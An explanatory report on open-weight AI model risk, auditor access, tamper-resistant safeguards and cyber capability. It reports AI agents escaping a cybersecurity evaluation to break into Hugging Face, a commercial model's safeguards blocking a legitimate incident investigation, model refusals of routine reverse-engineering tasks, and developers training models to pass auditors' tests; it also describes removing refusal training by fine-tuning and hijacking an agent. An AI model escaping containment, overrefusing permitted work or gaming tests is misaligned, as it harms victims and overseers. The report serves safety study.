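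A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which prompts might expose a fault. They can find faults this way but can't rule them out. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from doing this calculation on open models and then trying the resulting text on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal states, which may expose failures that very few prompts would trigger, and fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

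White-box evidence can be hard to use, however. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. But a capable model's internal states almost certainly contain what the user has just said, whether or not the model panders. The auditor would then have to work out how the model uses that information, which is much harder.

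*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model and gives evidence about the actual system, whereas very broad access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong, since Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved differently through the API and on the website. The two papers are still compatible, because a legal minimum can be lower than what a rigorous audit needs.

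### Running experiments on someone else's computers

In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and controls what each group of users can do with it. Casper and colleagues apply this idea to audits. They describe an API through which an auditor could run any white-box method but not copy the weights.

A service of this kind already exists for open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation helps to fund. Researchers use it through a Python library called NNsight:

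1. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, without loading the model's weights.
2. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and records where each one connects to the model.
3. NDIF, which already has the model in memory, carries out those operations between the model's own steps.
4. The server sends back only the results that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which changed the model's output from "truth" to "lie". Researchers can also calculate gradients and train small additions to a model this way. Many researchers can share one copy of a model because each experiment leaves the original weights unchanged. In its developers' tests, NDIF was faster than loading the model on a separate machine for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

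The same paper surveys 184 interpretability papers to show why such a service might help. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, although much better open-weight models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties are part of the reason. That is likely, but many researchers also prefer small models because they are quicker to experiment on and easier to analyse, and a better service wouldn't change that.

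NDIF doesn't offer closed models. Its developers think companies could host theirs in a similar way, and Anthropic has built an internal system, Garçon, that lets its own researchers inspect and modify large models remotely. The main technical obstacle is that internal states can reveal the weights. Many steps in a network multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights W:

*y* = W*x*

Someone who can read both *x* and *y* for enough different tokens can solve for W. If *x* has 7,168 numbers, the internal width of Kimi K3, then 7,168 suitable tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, would be enough in principle. Rounding would make this harder in practice, and a large model has many matrices. But a company that wanted to protect its weights would still have to limit what leaves the server, and some of those limits would block legitimate experiments. Casper and colleagues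 therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also describe a system in which auditors develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one.

Auditors could avoid most of these limits by working on site at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They respond to the worry that auditors would leak secrets by pointing out that companies already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

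### Safe harbour and government testing

Outside researchers who have only API access also risk being sued or losing their accounts if they try to get around a model's safeguards to report a weakness, because companies' terms of service often forbid such attempts. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. This would protect black-box research without giving anyone deeper access.

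Government testers have received more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British testing institutes. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws in it. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. Open weights would not have been a substitute for this access, because the flaws were in the product around the model.

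### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise.

Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Its staff can therefore learn far more about how Anthropic trains and uses Claude than anyone can learn about K3 by downloading it, but Anthropic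 withholds design details that Moonshot AI publishes.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may see, which includes checkpoints, source code and training data. Goodfire's researchers will study models' internals during training. Outsiders could not do this research on a finished open-weight model, though its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

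The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised, researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind one, and readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust.

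### Problems when the developer controls access

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credits from the companies. An evaluator that refuses payment may still hesitate to offend a company whose cooperation it will need again.

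A developer can also withdraw or restrict access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's token probabilities and with the upload limit for fine-tuning. A researcher who plans a three-year project around an API has no remedy if the company changes it in the second year, whereas anyone who has downloaded K3 can keep using the same files.

Finally, the developer can monitor researchers by logging every prompt they send to its API. If it learns an auditor's test questions this way, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies discussed having staff observe embedded teams. Employees may also fear the consequences of speaking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said publicly that they thought their contact with evaluators was the reason, according to CNBC's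 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke rules on handling sensitive information.

Laws could fix some of these problems by setting minimum terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what that means. They propose describing the model access, information and time that evaluators receive, so that people can compare evaluations.

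However, embedded evaluation could not replace open weights under any set of rules. It gives access to a few dozen people at most, to answer questions agreed with the company, and other scientists can't repeat their experiments.

### What it costs a university to use Kimi K3

Researchers may be unable to use a model even when its weights are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a component available and making it accessible, meaning that people have the money, skills and documentation to use it. By this standard, a closed model with a free website can be more accessible to most people than an open-weight model that needs a cluster. The paper's example from early 2025 is DeepSeek V3, which needed eight H200 GPUs that cost about $256,000, not including the servers.

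K3 is about four times as large. It needs 32 H100s, which cost $64 an hour to rent at Hyperstack's spot price of $2 per chip. Solaiman and colleagues give a price of $25,000 per chip, so buying 32 would cost $800,000, plus servers, networking and electricity.

Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the requirement for Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, at 3.25 TB, or about 8 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, K3 would need:

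2.8 trillion × 8 bytes = 22.4 TB, or 280 H100s with 80 GB each

A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, which would double the number of chips needed. These estimates are low because they leave out some working memory.

| Task | H100s | Rental per day |
|---|---|---|
| Running K3 | 32 | $1,500 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 32 or somewhat more | $1,500 or somewhat more |
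| Fine-tuning all the weights | 280 to 560 | $13,000 to $27,000 |

The middle row refers to methods such as LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. These methods should work on roughly the same hardware that runs K3, if the training software can handle K3's 4-bit format. They are enough for many experiments, but not for studying what happens when every weight can change.

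By the usual estimate, training K3 on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 280 H100s could finish in under an hour even at a tenth of their rated speed. But a group would spend most of its money on failed runs and on chips that sit idle while someone works out how to split the model across 35 servers. A well-funded laboratory could afford this for one important experiment, but a doctoral student who wanted to repeat it with five random seeds probably couldn't.

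Public and commercial services reduce these costs. NDIF runs mainly on DeltaAI, a publicly funded computer at the University of Illinois, and has hosted Llama 3.1 405B for early testers. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers time on public and donated computers. The company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a fine-tuning service, in 2025. Customers write their own training procedure for an open-weight model, and the company supplies the chips and engineering.

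These services depend on open weights, because the hosts need the developer's permission to run a model. They share some of the weaknesses of closed APIs, since a host can drop a model or change the software that runs it. But a researcher who loses access to one host can take the same weights to another.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes combining several kinds of access, depending on how dangerous a model is. Government safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set risk thresholds, and developers would test each model against them before release. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox",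 without obtaining the weights. The paper accepts that some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and that most of the world would then go without them.

The Open Source Initiative has argued that openness is binary, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. That is an objection to calling the restricted tiers "open", so developers could answer it by using another word.

The practical objections are more serious. A vetted researcher's copy can leak as easily as any other file. Meta limited the first LLaMA to approved applicants, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly. A sandbox is safer, but other scientists can't check the results unless they are admitted too. Any vetting process will also tend to favour people with recognised credentials in fields already considered important. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing researchers this way may exclude contributions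 nobody foresaw.

The thresholds would also have to bind every leading developer. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because of possible biological and chemical risks, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on a general index of ability. The index doesn't measure those risks, but if the updated R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, withholding Opus 4's weights would have denied them to outside researchers without keeping the capability from anyone else.

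Delayed release is less demanding for developers, since the weights eventually become public. A delay helps only if it gives testers time to find problems and the developer time to act on them. Moonshot and Z.ai each waited 11 days between announcing their latest models and publishing the weights, whereas Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to take four months.

Özcan and colleagues also warn that publishing training data along with the weights could help people retrain a model for harmful purposes. This conflicts with the case for fully open models, because outsiders need the data to look for poisoned documents and leaked test questions. The sandbox could offer a compromise by letting researchers search a dataset they can't download.

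## Experiments on safeguards that must survive release

A company that runs a closed model can try to stop misuse by filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns in an account's history, banning users or replacing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

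Filters and monitoring on a developer's servers don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, which helps honest users prevent accidents, but anyone can run the model without it. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights. The usual one is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove this behavior.

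Several research groups have tried to build more durable safeguards, mostly by modifying models that were already trained. Papers that propose a safeguard often report that it withstood further training on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers ran the attacks.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

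In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether preventing a model from learning certain facts is a more durable safeguard than training it to suppress them. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, but some were trained on filtered data.

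The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and cleared almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

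To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four answers together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

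The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. Casper and O'Brien acknowledge in their later paper that the filter also discarded many harmless documents, so a biologist might still notice gaps these tests miss.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added to finished models could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't weaken the filtered models' safeguard either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal states when a hazardous topic comes up. Ordinary users could remove a safeguard that fragile by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

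In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is a small amount, less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make and more dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues also ran the attacks on their own defence, so it still needs the kind of outside test that earlier methods failed.

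### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied information.

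How much this matters depends on what the model adds for someone who already has the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text with a search tool could read it without the model. But experts search more effectively than beginners, and a model that knows a field may also be better at finding and combining sources than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

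Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in only a small part of the data, to explain a laboratory technique, whereas it can be rude or comply with a bad request without specialised knowledge. Tice and colleagues could not prevent emergent misalignment by changing the pretraining data, which fits this explanation.

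### Putting sensitive knowledge in removable modules

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good use for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train an unfiltered model for them and a filtered one for everyone else, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one run. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic.

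Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The modules sit beside the layer's main feed-forward block, called the core:

output = core(*x*) + Σ *m*ᵢ × moduleᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the block's input, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from this text, but in the main experiment the core and other shared parts learned from it only half the time. When the text is general, the core always learns, and one time in five a randomly chosen module also runs, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's virology-specific knowledge.

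The researchers tried this on models with 800 million parameters. They used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model on each subject by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

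A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. By this measure, GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. It produced five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

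GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data by subject. The average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which let unlabelled virology papers through as general text. The researchers think once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be an advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

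A ratio of 0.60 is far from the ideal of 0. Some of the remaining skill is a general command of scientific English, so the ratio doesn't show whether the model could help with a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also tested durability much more gently than *Deep Ignorance* did, retraining their models on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. They report that removal became more durable as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they used the same amount of retraining text at every size, so the attack became weaker relative to the original training.

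A simpler approach worked almost as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a base model without the sensitive text, then used LoRA to train a small adapter for each subject. This approach did worse than GRAM when several adapters were on at once or when half the labels were missing. The researchers have not yet tested either approach with post-training, which might weaken the separation. Both would also struggle with subjects that are hard to separate, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

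A developer could use either approach to publish a model without its sensitive parts and keep the complete version for vetted users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open-weight release. This objection seems too strong for most research, since outsiders could still inspect, change and keep a working model. But they would be studying a different model from the one vetted users have, and they couldn't check what the missing parts do.

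### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Any of these safeguards might fail, so a developer also needs to know what people could do with the model without them. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently the published version refuses harmful requests, but that rate is little guide to how a modified version will behave. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers modified gpt-oss-120b before its release to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it would then surpass existing models.

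The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. Playing this role, they removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods to make it as capable as possible in each field. They did not publish the modified versions.

They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

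- **Biology, against o3:** On OpenAI's own tests, the modified gpt-oss was one point better on one test and worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.
- **Biology, against open-weight models:** It was generally the strongest. It beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points on average on the SecureBio tests, even when R1 could search the web.
- **Cybersecurity:** It scored below o3 on every test. In simulated company networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

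The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same training. But they may have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, because they had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, though outsiders can now repeat much of the work on the published weights.

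In a side result, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training but not in o4-mini's. This may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every flagged document. A model may be able to learn most of the same facts from the half that remains.

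### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other models relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Tse and colleagues, in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, summarise the argument that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The approach helps evaluators avoid blaming a model for information that anyone could find with a search engine, and it gives them something specific to measure. However, Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

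Each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose every new open model scores 4 points higher on a test of hazardous biology than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 40 points, and nobody has had to justify an increase of that size.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that small increases in risk from one open model to the next don't add up to a dangerous level unnoticed. A developer could do this by comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years earlier, or by setting a risk limit that no open release may exceed.

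A fixed limit also has a drawback. Once one company has published a model above it, a second company that withholds a similar model protects almost nobody and deprives researchers of the weights. The marginal risk of the second release is small, so comparing a model with those already available is more useful for judging one company's decision than for deciding how capable open models in general should become.

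### Sixteen open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems, grouped by stage in a model's life:

| Stage | What the problems concern |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent, how to filter many languages and media, and whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Training methods | Removing knowledge durably, teaching a model false beliefs about hazards, and stopping it from using hazardous text it is given |
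| Testing | Creating shared benchmarks for modified models, choosing which modifications to test, finding the most effective ones cheaply, and checking thousands of models |
| Staged release | Keeping part of a model on the developer's server securely and without long delays, and using special hardware or encryption |
| Tracing | Recognising modified copies, working out which model another came from, and proving how a model was trained |

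O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a model false beliefs by training it on hazardous documents that a language model had rewritten to include errors. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

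Developers could improve most quickly in testing, since OpenAI has already shown one way to do it. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is durable or just makes the published version look safe.

### The case for a wider safety margin

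Tse and colleagues argue that developers should leave more room for error before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through an API. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes it harder to control where the model is used and who misuses it. Every kind of user gets access at once, and one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it. A capability that is acceptable behind an API could therefore be too dangerous in an open release.

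Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Tests of the safeguarded version would then understate the danger most for larger models, where accurate testing matters most. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing modified versions of gpt-oss, but it judged them against the same "High" level that it uses for closed products. Tse and colleagues' argument implies that the level should be lower for an open release.

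The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify the model.
- **Yellow:** The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first.
- **Red:** The developer should suspend the release.

The rule for the green zone is demanding because it covers versions the developer will never see. In the yellow zone, the developer of a closed model could rely on identity checks and filters, but these no longer help once the weights are public.

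Tse and colleagues don't say how much wider the margin should be. They recommend an overall judgement based on the four considerations, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Their approach also allows the limit to change. For example, a capability that is too dangerous now might become acceptable in a few years if screening of DNA orders improves.

Tse and colleagues also use the moving baseline to decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. If closed models keep improving, an open model with a given dangerous capability will qualify for lighter checks each year, although the capability is no less dangerous. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases across many releases have added up.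 Developers could also base the amount of testing on what a modified model can do, regardless of how far it trails the closed ones.

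## What has happened after weights were released

Nobody has a log of every request made to an open-weight model, whereas a company that runs a closed model can keep one. People therefore learn how open-weight models are used from download counts, hosting services' records, and a few incidents that someone chose to report.

### How far released models spread

Hugging Face shows a download count for every model it hosts, and researchers often use these counts to rank models, as Miller and colleagues did to choose their eight families. The count records requests for a model's files, so a test server that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one. Copies that people share outside Hugging Face are not counted.

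Derivative models are harder to count. Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to say which model theirs is derived from, and many of the derivatives listed there are quantized copies that behave much like the original. Others never appear on the site. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Someone counting models by country could reasonably list that model as American or Chinese.

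In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. This evidence can show why firms choose these models, but three companies are too few to establish how many firms use them.

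Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of these models because they leave out companies that run a model on their own servers. But they also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could overstate the open models' share.

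A share of tokens also differs from a share of spending, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models handled 60 of every 100 tokens at a tenth of the closed models' price, they would account for only 6 ÷ (6 + 40), or 13%, of spending.

A Chinese model may also be only a small part of a company's AI use. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent but told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

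### Why nobody can undo a release

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month, and neither Z.ai nor any government can now suspend that model worldwide. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, this benefits users, who get a model that its provider can't change or retire, but it also makes the risk of misuse permanent if the model is dangerous.

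Like developers who release model weights, software maintainers can't recall old versions. When the OpenSSL project fixed the Heartbleed bug, it published a corrected version, which Linux distributions packaged and administrators installed, often through an automatic update. Some servers kept running the faulty version for years.

An administrator who doesn't install the OpenSSL patch leaves their own server open to attack, whereas someone who ignores a fix to a model's weights can put other people at risk. If Moonshot discovered that Kimi K3 gave dangerous help with some kind of attack and published corrected weights, honest users might switch, but people who wanted that help would keep the old files and lose nothing by it, while their victims would be harmed.

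Some faults, such as a backdoor or a tendency to flatter, do hurt the people running the model, so they would want the correction, but it would spread less easily than a software patch. Many programs on a computer can share one copy of a library, and updating that copy fixes all of them. A fully fine-tuned model has its own copy of every weight, so correcting the base model doesn't change it. Its owner would have to either repeat the fine-tuning on the new base or try adding the difference between the old and new base weights to the fine-tuned model, and then test the result.

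Owners also have to know that the problem affects them. Security databases list which versions of a software library contain a known flaw, and administrators can scan their computers for those versions. But a renamed derivative of a model may carry no record of the original. The committees report that replacing such models can take a company months.

Further training can also make a released model more dangerous. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by further post-training alone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this raised the model's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but those who could were able to start from GLM-5.2's released weights.

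### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2.

This happened because an attacker might ask a model the same questions as an investigator, and a filter that checks only the text has trouble telling them apart. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which systems it could reach and how it got in. AISI had a milder version of the problem when it tested another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model sometimes refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Incident investigators routinely do reverse engineering.

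Investigators who run a model on their own servers also don't have to send stolen passwords or customer records to another company during an attack.

Open weights helped one defender in this emergency, but a closed model might also have helped if its developer had approved the security team in advance and relaxed the filters for it. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But such a programme helps only admitted organisations, and a company that has just been attacked may not have time to apply. The attack came from a closed model that its developer was running at the time.

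### How far open models trail in cyber capability

Defenders with early access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar open models appear. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

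The second kind of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't the best closed model even then. DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months, so the "4 to 7 months" describes GLM-5.2 rather than DeepSeek.

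AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. These networks also have no defenders watching for an intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

The open models were cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This would partly make up for V4-Pro's weaker performance if some of the attempts took different paths.

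AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. The article suggests that the alarm about open models might therefore exceed the threat, but GLM-5.3's results soon weakened that argument.

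### The dispute over GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release. Concordia wrote the framework on open-weight risks with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge of the company.

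On 29 September, about a month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks without human help, much as Mythos Preview could, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. The table combines their results with those of other tests of the model.

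| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in source code | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
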